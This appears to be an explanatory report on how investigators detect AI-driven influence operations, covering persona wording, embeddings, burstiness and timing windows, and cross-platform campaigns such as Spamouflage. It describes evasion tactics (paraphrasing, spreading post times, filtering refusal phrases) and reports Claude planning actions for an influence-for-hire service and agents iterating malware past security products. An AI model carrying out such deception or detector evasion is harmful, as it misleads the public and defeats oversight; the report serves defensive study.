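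This makes the campaign's success hard to judge. Investigators often use the Breakout Scale, which ranks operations by how far their content spreads across platforms and into public life. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits campaigns seeking virality but can miss those that try to build relationships or join a community. The criticism is fair, but a campaign's failure to go viral is not evidence that its relationships were effective. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats the influence of AI-supported campaigns on public opinion as an open question.

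People still created the personas and maintained the clients' narratives, while Claude made tactical choices within them. Anthropic calls this kind of use semi-autonomous, but it does not say what share of decisions a person checked. It also does not describe Claude using engagement figures to rewrite the campaign's plan. The case therefore documents Claude planning individual actions, which is more than AI-assisted writing, but not the complete outer loop or an autonomous swarm.

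### Would agents improve themselves through constant experiments?

One of the boldest predictions about swarms concerns the missing part of the loop. Schroeder and colleagues write that agents with enough feedback may run "millions of micro-A/B tests", spread the winning versions at machine speed and improve far faster than people could. In an A/B test, two comparable groups each see a different version of something, and the tester keeps the version that gets the better response. Advertisers routinely use such tests, and an agent could too, but it is doubtful whether an influence operation can get enough good feedback for millions of them.

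Anyone running a social media account can see some responses, including likes, replies and new followers. An agent can also read the replies, which tells it more than counting them would. But these responses measure attention. Mocking and admiring replies both raise the count, and an operator can't tell from either how someone will vote. Eady and colleagues needed repeated surveys to look for changes in opinion, and an operator would rarely have comparable data.

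Measuring even attention precisely takes many views. Suppose 1% of viewers respond to one version of a message and 1.2% respond to another. A conventional test, with an 80% chance of detecting that difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none, needs about 43,000 views of each version. If the second version doubles the response to 2%, about 2,300 views of each are enough. A million tests would then require about 4.6 billion views for the larger difference and about 85 billion for the smaller one. If none of the versions differed at all, about 50,000 of those million tests would still wrongly find a difference.

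Most known campaigns have far smaller audiences than that. Anthropic found that most of the content in its 2026 cases drew little or no authentic engagement. One Telegram post that it traced to a Russian state-media operation had about 2,000 views, which is fewer than the easy test requires for even one side.

An operator also can't randomly assign people to see different versions of a post, as a reliable A/B test requires. When two accounts post two versions, the social network's ranking system determines who sees each one, so one version may do better because of friendlier followers or a quieter news day rather than its wording. Fake engagement can also distort the results. On the commercial platform with the preparatory period, dashboards counted likes and views from the operation's own fake accounts, and in one case the recorded figures ran into the millions. A model that treated such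 figures as public approval would be learning from activity the operation had generated itself.

An operation can get around some of these limits. It can waste fewer views by showing the better-performing version of a message more often as results arrive, and it can combine results from many accounts. It can also test messages on simulated people before posting, although Anthropic warns that success with simulated targets may not carry over to a real audience. A modest number of experiments testing large differences on a popular subject is quite feasible, but millions of fine-grained ones are much less plausible for an operation that struggles to get noticed.

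Neither the 2025 case nor any of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's 2026 report includes automated experiments that steered later content. This is only limited evidence that operators don't run such experiments, because Anthropic sees only activity that passes through Claude and says its view of an operation ends once the campaign goes live, which is when the experiments would take place.

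The same report does describe a self-correcting loop in espionage, where agents working for a Russian group checked whether security products detected the group's malware and kept modifying it until the products no longer detected it. The feedback was quick and clear, since a product either flagged the file or did not. It is much harder to tell whether a comment has made someone more favourable to a politician. An account suspension is also clear feedback, but it may come weeks late and without a reason. Agents may therefore find it easier to learn what gets accounts removed than what persuades people.

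Successful experiments would also create a new trace. Once the other accounts adopt a winning version, the accounts begin to resemble one another again in subject or argument, even if their wording differs. To keep them different, an operator has to give up some of the benefit of the experiment.

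## Tone adaptation: one message written in different styles

A language model can reword a message as often as an operator likes, at almost no cost. In the fictional ring-road campaign, the commuter can complain about a wasted half-hour, the shopkeeper can worry about deliveries, and a retired nurse can write about ambulances. All three posts support the road, but a search for copied text would not link them.

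### What shapes an agent's wording

A language model's output depends on everything in its input, which usually includes a different persona description, stored history of past writing, and current conversation for each account. Two agents with the same goal therefore write different posts, and one agent writes differently to an angry stranger than to an ally. *IO Factory* similarly generates each simulated citizen's behaviour from a persona and the posts that citizen can see.

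Researchers have used this technique to imitate real people. In *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025) had GPT-4 write Reddit comments about the 2016 US election in the voices of real and invented partisans. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) imitated 6,326 Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages to produce training material for detectors. One model summarised each user's past conversations as a short persona, and another wrote a reply at the point in a thread where the real user had replied. In some cases the second model was also given similar past threads by that user, which made the imitations harder to detect.

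In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open-weight models imitate users of X, Bluesky and Reddit, and trained a classifier to tell the imitations from human replies. Adding a persona description made almost no difference to the classifier's accuracy. Adding examples of the user's own replies lowered it by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant past posts lowered it by a further 2 to 10. A description seems to affect what a model writes about more than how closely it matches a particular person's style.

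### Copied text, machine-written text and shared claims

Text-based detectors can check for copied wording, for signs that a machine wrote a post, or for many posts that make the same claim. A campaign can evade one of these checks without evading the others.

Software can find copied text by counting the words or short phrases that two posts share. This works well against employees who paste the same message, but it fails when the wording changes. A classifier can examine a post's style to judge whether a machine wrote it, but machine authorship is a poor sign of coordination, because an honest user may polish a post with a chatbot and a paid employee may write propaganda by hand. Investigators find a shared claim by comparing what posts mean, regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote them.

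Three posts about the ring road illustrate the difference:

1. "The ring road would take lorries out of the high street."
2. "Build the bypass and the town centre finally gets rid of heavy traffic."
3. "The ring road would take customers out of the high street."

Posts 1 and 2 make the same argument but share only 2 of their 20 different words ("the" and "of"), an overlap of 0.10. Posts 1 and 3 take opposite sides but share 9 of 11, an overlap of 0.82, so a search for copied text would link them instead of posts 1 and 2.

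Embeddings can correct this. A model learns from many examples to give similar lists of numbers to texts with similar meanings. Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, for road building, relief from traffic and harm to shops. Post 1 might get (3, 4, 0), post 2 (4, 3, 0) and post 3 (3, 0, 4). Treated as a vector, each list has length 5, so the cosine similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / 25 = 0.96 for posts 1 and 2, and (3 × 3) / 25 = 0.36 for posts 1 and 3.

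| Pair | Word overlap | Similarity of the invented embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (same argument) | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| 1 and 3 (opposite arguments) | 0.82 | 0.36 |

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, none with a clear label, and posts on the same subject are often close together even when they disagree. An investigator therefore has to check which side each post takes, then look for accounts that repeatedly make the same claims at the same time. Genuine supporters also repeat one another's arguments, which probably explains why similar wording was such a poor signal in Twitter's archive.

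### Whether people can tell

*LLMs Among Us* (Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner, 2024) describes an early test at the University of Notre Dame that put 30 bots and a group of volunteers on a private server running Mastodon, an open-source social network. Each bot used GPT-4, Llama 2 Chat or Claude 2 to play one of ten personas. Several personas imitated accounts from real influence operations, such as the Russian-run account of Jenna Abrams, an invented journalist whose stories reached mainstream news outlets. The bots and volunteers discussed world news in three rounds of four days each. The volunteers knew that some accounts were bots, but not what proportion.

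Across 36 surveys, 26 students classified 42% of accounts correctly. The persona affected detection much more than the model did. On a scale where 100% means perfect identification of a persona's bots, scores ranged from 13% for the Abrams persona and one other to 59% for the easiest. Scores for the three models were within about 5 points of one another.

The 42% figure can't be compared directly with a coin toss, because bots probably outnumbered people in each round and participants ticked only the accounts they suspected. Anyone who ticked cautiously would have scored below 50%. The human volunteers also played personas from the same descriptions as the bots, which must have made them harder to recognise as people. On the other hand, the bots had no memory of earlier conversations, and all three models are now long out of date. The study is good evidence that people could already mistake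 bots for humans in 2024, but it doesn't reliably estimate how often they did.

*The Collective Turing Test* (2025) tested whether people could tell AI-written Reddit discussions from human ones. Many participants described the AI versions as too polite and formal, with no slang or swearing. Longer conversations were not significantly easier to tell apart.

#### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to commenters who persuade them. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments.

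*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the experiment's design and analyses 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit later allowed the moderators to release. Some comments were generic. Others used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had inferred from their posting history. A third group came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 replies and a model chose one. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) notes that researchers reviewed the comments before posting them, so the accounts were not autonomous.

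The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users in April. Users objected that they had never consented, that the forum banned undisclosed automation, and that the accounts had invented professions and personal traumas. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, and the lead researcher received a formal warning. The Zurich team had presented the work as a response to a real danger, citing warnings in the abstract of *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) that malicious actors could use generative AI to manipulate public opinion. That danger makes the research question important, but it does not resolve the objection that the researchers deceived people who had not agreed to take part.

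The deltas are evidence of persuasion in a forum where people ask others to challenge their views, and that persuasion may not carry over to other settings. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), for instance, a chatbot that covertly argued against users' views on universal basic income shifted those views by only 0.034 standard deviations.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about detection. Nobody asked users which comments a machine had written, so their failure to expose the accounts does not measure how well they could have recognized them. The accounts also showed few signs of coordination. The 1,532 released comments appeared in 1,515 different threads and argued against whatever each poster believed, so a search by meaning would not have found a single claim repeated across them.

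The comments nevertheless shared a pattern. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 75% cited outside sources, 65% appealed to personal experience and 93% contained some disagreement. Earlier studies found that most human comments on the same forum made no claim to authority. However, the studies covered different threads, and a language model did the labelling, with people checking samples. Some of the pattern may also come from the accounts' task, since people trying equally hard to win deltas might write similarly.

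### Whether classifiers can tell

Automatic detectors did badly outside the laboratory at first. In 2023, Yang and Menczer, in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for "as an AI language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when it refused a request. Most of the accounts in a sample probably belonged to people quoting ChatGPT, but some suspicious ones kept linking to the same three websites. The researchers followed those links and found a network of 1,140 accounts that mostly promoted cryptocurrency, which they named fox8 after one of the sites.

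Botometer, a widely used bot detector, recognised almost none of the accounts as bots. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, gave near-zero probabilities of AI authorship even to posts in which the bots called themselves AI language models. OpenAI's own classifier was more promising. When Yang and Menczer averaged its scores over each account's posts, it separated the bots from a set of human accounts with an F1 of 0.84. But it also flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen accounts, and when they inspected the 250 with the highest scores, only a few looked suspicious. Many of the errors came from very short posts such as "thank you" and "amen", which both scored above the cutoff. OpenAI later withdrew the tool.

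Classifiers that researchers have since trained on social media posts work much better. When Pagan and colleagues gave models only a persona description, their classifier was right at least 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was still right about 70% to 80% of the time after the researchers tried several ways of making the text sound more human, including picking the most human-looking of 20 drafts. Replies imitating X users were the hardest to detect, and those imitating Reddit users were the easiest. Models trained to follow instructions were easier to detect than versions without that training, perhaps because the training makes their style more regular.

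These conditions favoured the classifier. It was trained and tested on replies from the same model, and half the messages were machine-written. An investigator rarely knows which model an operation uses, and machine-written posts make up a much smaller share of the posts on a real platform.

Trokhymovych and colleagues tested detectors on more languages and a much larger model. Existing detectors had AUCs between 0.60 and 0.70 on their imitations, while the best detector they trained themselves reached 0.97. Its performance depended on the kind of message:

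| Messages tested | AUC of the best detector |
|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.98 |
| Telegram | 0.95 |
| Written by Gemma (8 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Written by Qwen (235 billion parameters) | 0.96 |
| Up to 50 characters | 0.92 |
| More than 150 characters | 0.99 |
| English | 0.98 |
| Chinese | 0.73 |

Short AI-written posts are harder to detect because they contain fewer clues. The effect of model size is less clear. Qwen's text was harder to detect than Gemma's, but the two models come from different companies, so they differ in more than size. Pagan and colleagues compared two sizes of Llama 3.1 and found that the larger one was no better at passing as human.

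Trokhymovych and colleagues then tested their detectors on the fox8 accounts, which had not been used in training. The AUC for single posts fell to about 0.72. But when they averaged the scores of all of an account's posts, one version of the detector reached an AUC of 0.99, and 20 posts per account were enough to reach about 0.97.

Averaging helps because the quirks of individual posts tend to cancel out. If the scores of bots and people followed bell curves of the same width, and every post were independent, averaging 20 posts would raise an AUC of 0.72 to more than 0.99. The measured improvement was slightly smaller because posts by the same person are not independent. Someone who naturally writes like a chatbot will do so in every post, so collecting more of their posts will not show that they are human.

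The fox8 result is encouraging, but it comes from an easy case. The bots used a 2023 model, and researchers found them only because some of their posts revealed that they were bots. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that a detector that works well on these bots may work poorly on more advanced ones.

Training a model on real posts can also make its text harder to identify. In *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026) used one small model, Qwen3 8B, to write replies on X in German and English, once with instructions alone and once after fine-tuning (further training) on real replies. Their best classifier had to label each reply as human, instructed or fine-tuned.

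| Language | F1 for instructed replies | F1 for fine-tuned replies |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| English | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Fine-tuning did not reliably help models avoid detection in the tests by Pagan and colleagues, and it made some models easier to detect. The instructed replies were also easy to recognise with a simple classifier that only weighted individual words. It scored 0.83 on them in German and 0.78 in English, about as well as the more elaborate method.

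### What varied wording leaves behind

Accounts that run on the same model share some of its stylistic traits, whatever their personas. Pagan and colleagues found that different models were identifiable by different features, such as their use of hashtags or emojis. Making the text more human shifted these differences more than it removed them, and average word length became the most useful clue on all three platforms. A detector therefore needs new examples whenever operators change models or methods. Even an accurate detector would link accounts to a model, not an operator. As ordinary people use AI to write more of their posts, a shared model becomes weaker evidence that accounts belong to the same operation.

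Emotional tone has lasted longer than most stylistic clues. Münker and colleagues found that instructed replies contained more positive emotion than human ones, which fits the excessive politeness that readers noticed in *The Collective Turing Test*. Pagan and colleagues found that measures of emotion and abusive language still separated human from machine text after they tried to make the machine text more human. But on X, the number of emotional and topical categories that often differed fell to 7 from between 15 and 20, and only three of the nine models still showed such differences. Schroeder and colleagues expect agents to use slang suited to the context, which would narrow the gap further. None of these studies tested the strongest current models, so emotional tone is a useful clue for detecting the smaller open-weight models they covered, but its value against newer systems is uncertain.

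Persona errors are easiest to see in an account's full history. The fox8 accounts made the crudest kind of error by revealing that they were bots. Yang and Menczer found 1,205 posts that did this, and 81% of them were refusals to write something harmful. The researchers predicted that operators would soon switch to models that do not refuse, or filter out such posts, which takes only a search for stock phrases.

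Contradictions are harder to filter out. In the Zurich archive, 657 comments claimed a first-person identity, an average of about 20 for each of the 33 accounts. Each claim may sound plausible in its own thread, but an investigator can check whether one person could be everything the account has claimed to be. Memory should help newer agents avoid contradictions, and a person could also help them by tracking their claims in a spreadsheet. How often current agents contradict themselves over several months is unknown, so a consistent biography should not count as evidence that an account is genuine.

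Similarity in meaning is the hardest sign of coordination for better models to remove, but they can hide it by giving each persona a different argument. If a commuter supports a proposed road because of traffic, a shopkeeper because of deliveries and a nurse because of ambulances, their posts will have less similar embeddings than three paraphrases of one argument. An investigator then has only their shared aim to go on, and genuine supporters have the same aim.

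Text is therefore more useful as evidence when combined with how accounts behave. The fox8 accounts wrote varied posts and looked human individually, but they followed one another in a dense cluster and promoted the same websites. Any two of them were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as any two in a comparison group of accounts that had also posted about AI. A better language model would have improved their posts without changing those connections.

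## Irregular posting times

Timestamps can link accounts whose posts have nothing else in common. If several accounts repeatedly post within seconds or minutes of one another, a single program may be working through a list of them. Very regular gaps between posts suggest a timer. An account that posts at every hour of the day for weeks may be automated, although a troll farm working in shifts can produce the same pattern. When a group of silent accounts all become very active at once, an operator may have activated them, or their owners may be reacting to the same news.

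Most detection methods count a shared action, such as resharing the same post, only if both accounts perform it within a set period, called a window. The reasoning, as Weber and Falzon (2021) explain in *Temporal Nuances of Coordination Network Semantics*, is that a group that wants to amplify a message has to boost it within a limited time.

### How regular is too regular

To measure how evenly an account posts, researchers often use its burstiness:

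B = (σ − μ)/(σ + μ)

Here μ is the mean gap between posts and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. An account that posts every hour on the hour has equal gaps, so σ is 0 and B is −1. If an account is equally likely to post at any moment, σ equals μ and B is about 0. People usually score above 0 because they post several times in a row and then stop. Suppose someone's gaps are 5, 5, 5, 5 and 480 minutes, the last while they sleep. The mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 190, so B = 90/290 ≈ 0.31.

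Goh and Barabási's *Burstiness and Memory in Complex Systems* (2008) used a related measure with the same range. It found that emails, phone calls and library loans were all bursty, while healthy heartbeats were not, scoring −0.73. *Ratio of Quantiles Indicates Burstiness with Fewer False Negatives* (2026) notes that no measure is universally accepted, and proposes one that misses fewer bursty signals than the conventional parameter.

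Burstiness ignores the time of day, so an account that posts in bursts all night can have the same B as a person who sleeps. It also describes only one account, and cannot show that two accounts are working together. (Some researchers use the word differently. In *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), "temporal burstiness" means peaks of activity that several accounts share.)

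### Why agents post unevenly

A simple scheduled bot posts whenever its timer goes off, but when an agent responds to what it reads, its timing depends on when other people post. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest case, in which many unconnected authors write the posts in a feed, so the posts arrive roughly at random. If an agent considers each post separately and answers some of them, its replies also come at random, which gives a B of about 0. A real feed is quiet at night and busy after big news, so replies to it should be burstier.

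This weakens short-window tests because the accounts no longer post on a shared schedule. Agents that reply to different posts will rarely post in the same minute, though those that quickly reply to the same post still will.

Agents that run on a timer can also post unevenly. Many agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, have a "heartbeat", a timer that prompts them to check the feed at set intervals. An agent may answer several posts within a second at one check and none at the next.

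Two studies of Moltbook interpret such irregularity in opposite ways. Both use the coefficient of variation, σ/μ, which is 1 when B is 0. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) treats a value below 0.5 (B below −0.33) as a sign that an agent was running by itself, and a value above 1 as a sign that a person was prompting it. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15% were below 0.5 and 55% were above 1. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active accounts that were still running near the end of their study. All but one had irregular gaps, with a coefficient of at least 0.7, but the researchers concluded that machines produced the activity. About 26% of the gaps were shorter than a second, and the busiest account had a median gap of 0.012 seconds.

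The studies are not directly comparable, because Li counted only posts while Zerhoudi and colleagues also counted comments. But the sub-second gaps are strong evidence that an account with irregular timing can be fully automated. Li's main check on the method is also doubtful. After a 44-hour shutdown, 88% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, which Li takes to mean that accounts prompted by people came back first. But elsewhere in the paper, Li says that the heartbeat-driven agents resumed before human operators did.

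*Autoreflection* (2026) gives a more cautious rule. Posting exactly on the hour or half-hour, day and night for a week, is close to proof of automation, but irregular posting is only weak evidence of a person. An agent may post off schedule because someone mentioned it, because it had to retry a failed request, or because its owner's laptop was off.

### What a longer window can find

A short window works well for accounts that act together, but it can miss accounts that act an hour apart. A longer window produces more coincidences by chance. Suppose accounts A and B each post exactly 10 times a day, at random and independently, which gives 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of posts, one from each account. The probability that B's post in a pair comes within 60 seconds before or after A's is 120/86,400, so the expected number of coincidences is 100 × 120/86,400 ≈ 0.14 a day. For a one-hour window, it is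 100 × 2/24 ≈ 8.3 a day.

Now suppose one operator runs both accounts, and B posts once at a random moment within an hour of each of A's posts. The one-hour window then includes all 10 matched pairs, plus an average of 90 × 2/24 = 7.5 of the other 90 pairs by chance. The total of 17.5 is 9.2 more than the 8.3 expected from chance alone. The standard deviation of such a count is roughly the square root of its mean, here √8.3 ≈ 2.9, so the excess is about 3.2 standard deviations. Over 30 days, the excess becomes 30 times as large but the standard deviation only √30 times, which puts the total about 17 standard deviations above chance.

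| B posts within | Window | Expected by chance per day | Seen per day | Standard deviations above chance, 1 day | Same, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds of A | 60 seconds | 0.14 | 10.1 | 27 | 147 |
| 1 hour of A | 60 seconds | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 1 hour of A | 1 hour | 8.3 | 17.5 | 3.2 | 17 |

The 60-second test exposes near-simultaneous accounts in a day, but even after a month it finds little if B takes up to an hour.

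An investigator who doesn't already suspect A and B has to check every pair of accounts, and a million accounts form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs. If the counts follow a bell curve, about 1 in 1,400 unconnected pairs, or roughly 350 million, will be at least 3.2 standard deviations above chance on any given day, so one day of data isn't enough to pick out A and B. A month is enough, because chance would almost never put even one pair 17 standard deviations above its expected count. In this simplified case, about a week would also be enough. Investigators can also require that both accounts share the same post or link, which removes most chance coincidences.

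### Daily rhythms and shared news

The example leaves out two things that make unconnected accounts coincide more often, the first of which is daily rhythm. In *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) found that the Telegram channels they studied posted mostly between 06:00 and 20:00 UTC. If A and B post only during those 14 hours, they will coincide within an hour about 14 times a day by chance, not 8.3. After a month, an investigator who still expected 8.3 a day would find them about 10 standard deviations above the expected total, and would find the same for any other unconnected pair that kept those hours and posted as often.

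The other is shared news. Activity on the same channels peaked together around missile strikes and diplomatic announcements, which the researchers took as a sign that the channels were reacting to events. In the Telegram data behind *TeleTwin*, messages about the Gaza and Iran conflicts rose to ten times their usual daily number on 13 June 2025, the first day of the war between Iran and Israel. If two accounts each post ten times as often, their posts coincide by chance a hundred times as often.

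Ordinary channels can also forward messages very quickly. In that data, one in ten forwarded messages appeared within about two minutes of the original. Investigators therefore need to compare suspected accounts with organic accounts that are active at similar hours on the same days, because ordinary activity in a busy week would look coordinated if compared with a quiet week.

### Timing tests on past campaigns

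In *Setting the clock*, Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) tested seven window lengths, from 10 seconds to a day, on 14 known campaigns. They linked accounts that reshared the same post within the window, sorted the linked accounts into groups and checked how many members of each group belonged to the campaign. In a campaign linked to Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, and another linked to Ghana and Nigeria, more than 80% of windows contained a group made up mostly of campaign accounts, even when the windows were short. In an Armenian and a Venezuelan campaign, short windows almost never contained such a group.

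Longer time windows revealed the slower campaigns but also mixed more organic accounts into the groups. Letting the windows overlap made little difference. The groups found with short windows contained few organic accounts, but the precision figures somewhat overstate this result because they cover only windows in which a group made up mostly of campaign accounts appeared. An investigator who does not know a campaign's pace therefore has no single best window length.

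One solution is to replace the cutoff with a gradual one. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, give each match between two accounts a weight:

weight = e^(−βΔt)/(n − 1)

Δt is the time between the two actions, n is the number of accounts that took the same action, and β controls how quickly the weight falls as Δt grows. If the weight halves every hour, a match 5 minutes apart keeps 94% of its weight, one an hour apart keeps 50%, and one six hours apart keeps 1.6%. The method then adds up the weights, so many slow matches can count as much as a few fast ones. Dividing by n − 1 reduces the weight of popular items, much as TF-IDF does.

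The researchers compared 20 methods and variants on 26 datasets, ranking them by a form of precision that rewards large groups consisting mostly of campaign accounts. Their full method, which combines four kinds of action, had the best average rank, 3.1. Tests for accounts that retweeted the same users within 60, 30 or 10 seconds had average ranks of 11.1, 12.8 and 13.7. This suggests that very short windows miss a lot, but it doesn't prove that gradual weighting caused the improvement. A method that applied fixed windows to mentions came a close second, at 3.4, and did slightly better than the full method when the researchers averaged ranks across all their measures.

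Coordination can also change over time. Tardelli, Nizzoli and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Dynamics of Coordinated Online Behavior*, followed groups of Twitter users before the 2019 British and 2020 American elections, using one-week windows that moved forward a day at a time. One group of Labour supporters almost doubled in size in five days. A group of Hong Kong protesters who supported Donald Trump shrank by more than half in the last couple of weeks before the American election. An analysis of the whole period at once merged some groups that behaved differently over time.

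Such groups may consist largely of genuine supporters, but changing membership also makes an operation harder to find. Adding up a month of coincidences works best when the same accounts match throughout. If A and B matched on only 10 of the 30 days, the excess would fall to 5.8 standard deviations, and more than a thousand unconnected pairs among a million accounts would reach that level by chance. Iannucci and colleagues simulated a campaign whose accounts took turns being active. Their method split the campaign into two groups when it used one kind of action, but found the whole campaign when it combined several.

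### Tests on accounts that use language models

Most of these results come from campaigns that predate AI agents. Schroeder and colleagues argue that agents can evade older detectors of synchronized posting by varying their posting rhythms, but they do not test this.

*TeleTwin* comes closest to testing the effect of irregular posting times. The researchers used a language model to write the campaign's posts and varied the posting times separately from the writing style. Ten channels either posted within five minutes of a set time or spread their posts over six hours. A synchrony detector checked whether channels posted in the same two-minute periods more often than expected, given how active they were. Its AUC was between 0.95 and 0.97 for the closely timed campaigns, but between 0.42 and 0.54 for the spread-out ones, about as good as guessing.

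The change in timing defeated that detector but did not hide the campaigns. The detector that compares the meaning of posts, which finds campaigns that push their message often, did equally well with either timing. The researchers also chose the posting times themselves. None of these studies both lets language-model agents decide when to post and measures how much their timing alone helps them avoid detection. Agents' natural irregularity could plausibly defeat short-window tests, but nobody has shown that it lets a whole operation escape detection.

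Timing can also reveal coordinated accounts that text does not. Li found four Moltbook accounts that wrote about a third of all comments. Their comments were more varied than usual, so a search for similar wording would probably have missed them. But on the 877 posts where more than one of them commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one operator's script visited the posts in order. Longer and less regular delays might have hidden this pattern.

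### Concealment costs speed

*TeleTwin* describes spreading posts out as having no downside for the operator, but it did not measure how many people the campaigns reached. Operators often post together deliberately. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* notes that many closely timed actions can exploit platforms' algorithms and make a view look popular. If 100 accounts each post once within five minutes, an average of 20 posts appear per minute. Over six hours, the same 100 posts appear about once every four minutes, which is much less likely to look like a sudden wave of support.

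Posts that are delayed also miss some of the audience's attention. In the Telegram data, half of all forwards came within about two hours of the original message. A campaign that spread its reaction to a news story evenly over six hours would have published only a third of its posts in the first two.

Slow posting hurts some campaigns more than others. An operation that wants to make a topic trend, or to answer a scandal two days before a vote, loses much of its effect by waiting. The influence-for-hire service that Anthropic found in 2025 seems to have wanted sustained contact with users, so it could post slowly. Slow posting may keep a short campaign hidden until it is over, but a campaign that runs for months leaves the long record investigators need to find it.

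## Coordination across several platforms

A long record helps only investigators who can see all of it. If an operation runs accounts on Facebook, X, Telegram and Reddit, each company holds only its own logs. The same operator may also pose as a commuter on one site and a shopkeeper on another, and no public register connects the two accounts.

Platforms also differ in format. A Telegram channel broadcasts to subscribers, a Reddit comment appears in a thread, and a TikTok post combines video, sound and text. *Detecting Coordinated Behaviour on Video-First Platforms* (2025) identifies TikTok's mix of media as a challenge for detecting coordination.

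### A cluster that no single company can see

Suppose the ring-road operation runs 20 accounts, four on each of five sites, and one day they all link to an article on a little-known website. An ordinary article of this kind gets links from an average of four unconnected accounts a day on each site. Each company therefore sees about eight accounts linking to the campaign's article, while someone with data from all five sites sees about 40.

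If accounts link to articles independently, the daily counts follow a Poisson distribution, which gives the chance that an ordinary article does as well.

| | One site | All five sites |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts expected by chance | 4 | 20 |
| Accounts seen | 8 | 40 |
| Chance of at least that many | 1 in 20 | 1 in 19,000 |
| Ordinary articles out of 10,000 that reach that number | about 500 | about 0.5 |

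No company would investigate 500 articles a day to find this one, but its combined count across platforms stands out. Real sites are less independent than this example assumes, because a big story becomes popular everywhere at once, so it is fairer to compare the article with others on the same subject.

The operation could leave even less evidence on each site. If its four accounts on a site each link to a different article, and the same four articles are used on all five sites, no two accounts on the same site share an article. A similarity network for one site would show no connections between them, while a network pooling all five sites would show four groups of five accounts, one for each article.

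### The 2023 operation on more than 50 platforms

Operators ran campaigns across many platforms before they had AI agents. Meta's *Second Quarter Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Torrey and colleagues, 2023) describes Spamouflage, a Chinese operation on more than 50 platforms and forums, including Facebook, X, YouTube, TikTok, Reddit, a Nigerian forum and a site for artists' portfolios. Meta removed 7,704 Facebook accounts and 954 Pages, and found links to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement.

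The operators worked in groups in different parts of China and apparently got their content and internet access from a central source. Each group worked office-like shifts, with breaks for lunch and supper. Hundreds of accounts posted the same "personal" comments on many sites, sometimes with a serial number in front, as if copied from a numbered list.

Even so, it took years to connect the parts. Researchers at the firm Graphika named the activity in 2019, and Meta and other companies then kept removing separate clusters of what looked like spam. *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration* (Rosen, 2023) reports that Meta could not confirm until 2023 that these clusters were one operation. Meta's investigation began with public reports of activity on other companies' sites.

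The operators' carelessness helped the investigators, who could search the internet for odd headlines such as "Rummors and truth of COVID-19". One account posted an article in English and Chinese with the two headlines swapped. Investigators might have taken longer to connect the parts of a more careful operation on as many sites.

Posting across many platforms did little to build the operation's audience. Its Pages had about 560,000 followers, but Meta judged that most were probably fake accounts that came with Pages bought from spammers. Many of the comments on its posts came from its own accounts. Using many sites made the content harder to remove because many companies had to act, but Nimmo and colleagues suggest that the operators may have posted so widely simply to fill a quota.

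### Reposted content, planted stories and lasting personas

The simplest cross-platform pattern is to repost the same content everywhere. A Spamouflage account typically posted an article five to ten times over a few days, and accounts on other sites did the same, so one article could appear hundreds of times. A text search finds such copies easily, but agents can defeat it by translating the article, turning it into a short post for X or an answer for Quora, and correcting the spelling. The operation still needs accounts on every site, and the versions all make the same claim.

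Some operations also plant a story on one site and amplify it on others, which hides where it came from. Spamouflage apparently wrote a 66-page "research paper" blaming the United States for COVID-19 and uploaded it to Zenodo, a public archive for research. It promoted the paper in two videos, cited the paper and videos in an article on several blogging sites, and used accounts on Facebook, X and Reddit to spread links to the article. Facebook could see accounts sharing the article, but it had no logs showing who had uploaded the paper.

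An agent could write a better paper than this one, which consistently misspelt the names of key people, and could adapt every later step to its audience. But the steps would still have to be connected, because readers of the amplifying posts need a link or a name that leads them to the story. Secondary Infektion, an earlier Russian operation, hid the connections between its accounts by typically using each one for a single article and then abandoning it, sometimes within minutes.

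An operation can also maintain the same persona on several sites, so that anyone who looks the person up finds more evidence that they exist. A network in Türkiye did this with invented brands, which had their own logos and hashtags on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and TikTok. Meta (2023) also found espionage groups in South Asia building more elaborate personas across the internet to withstand scrutiny.

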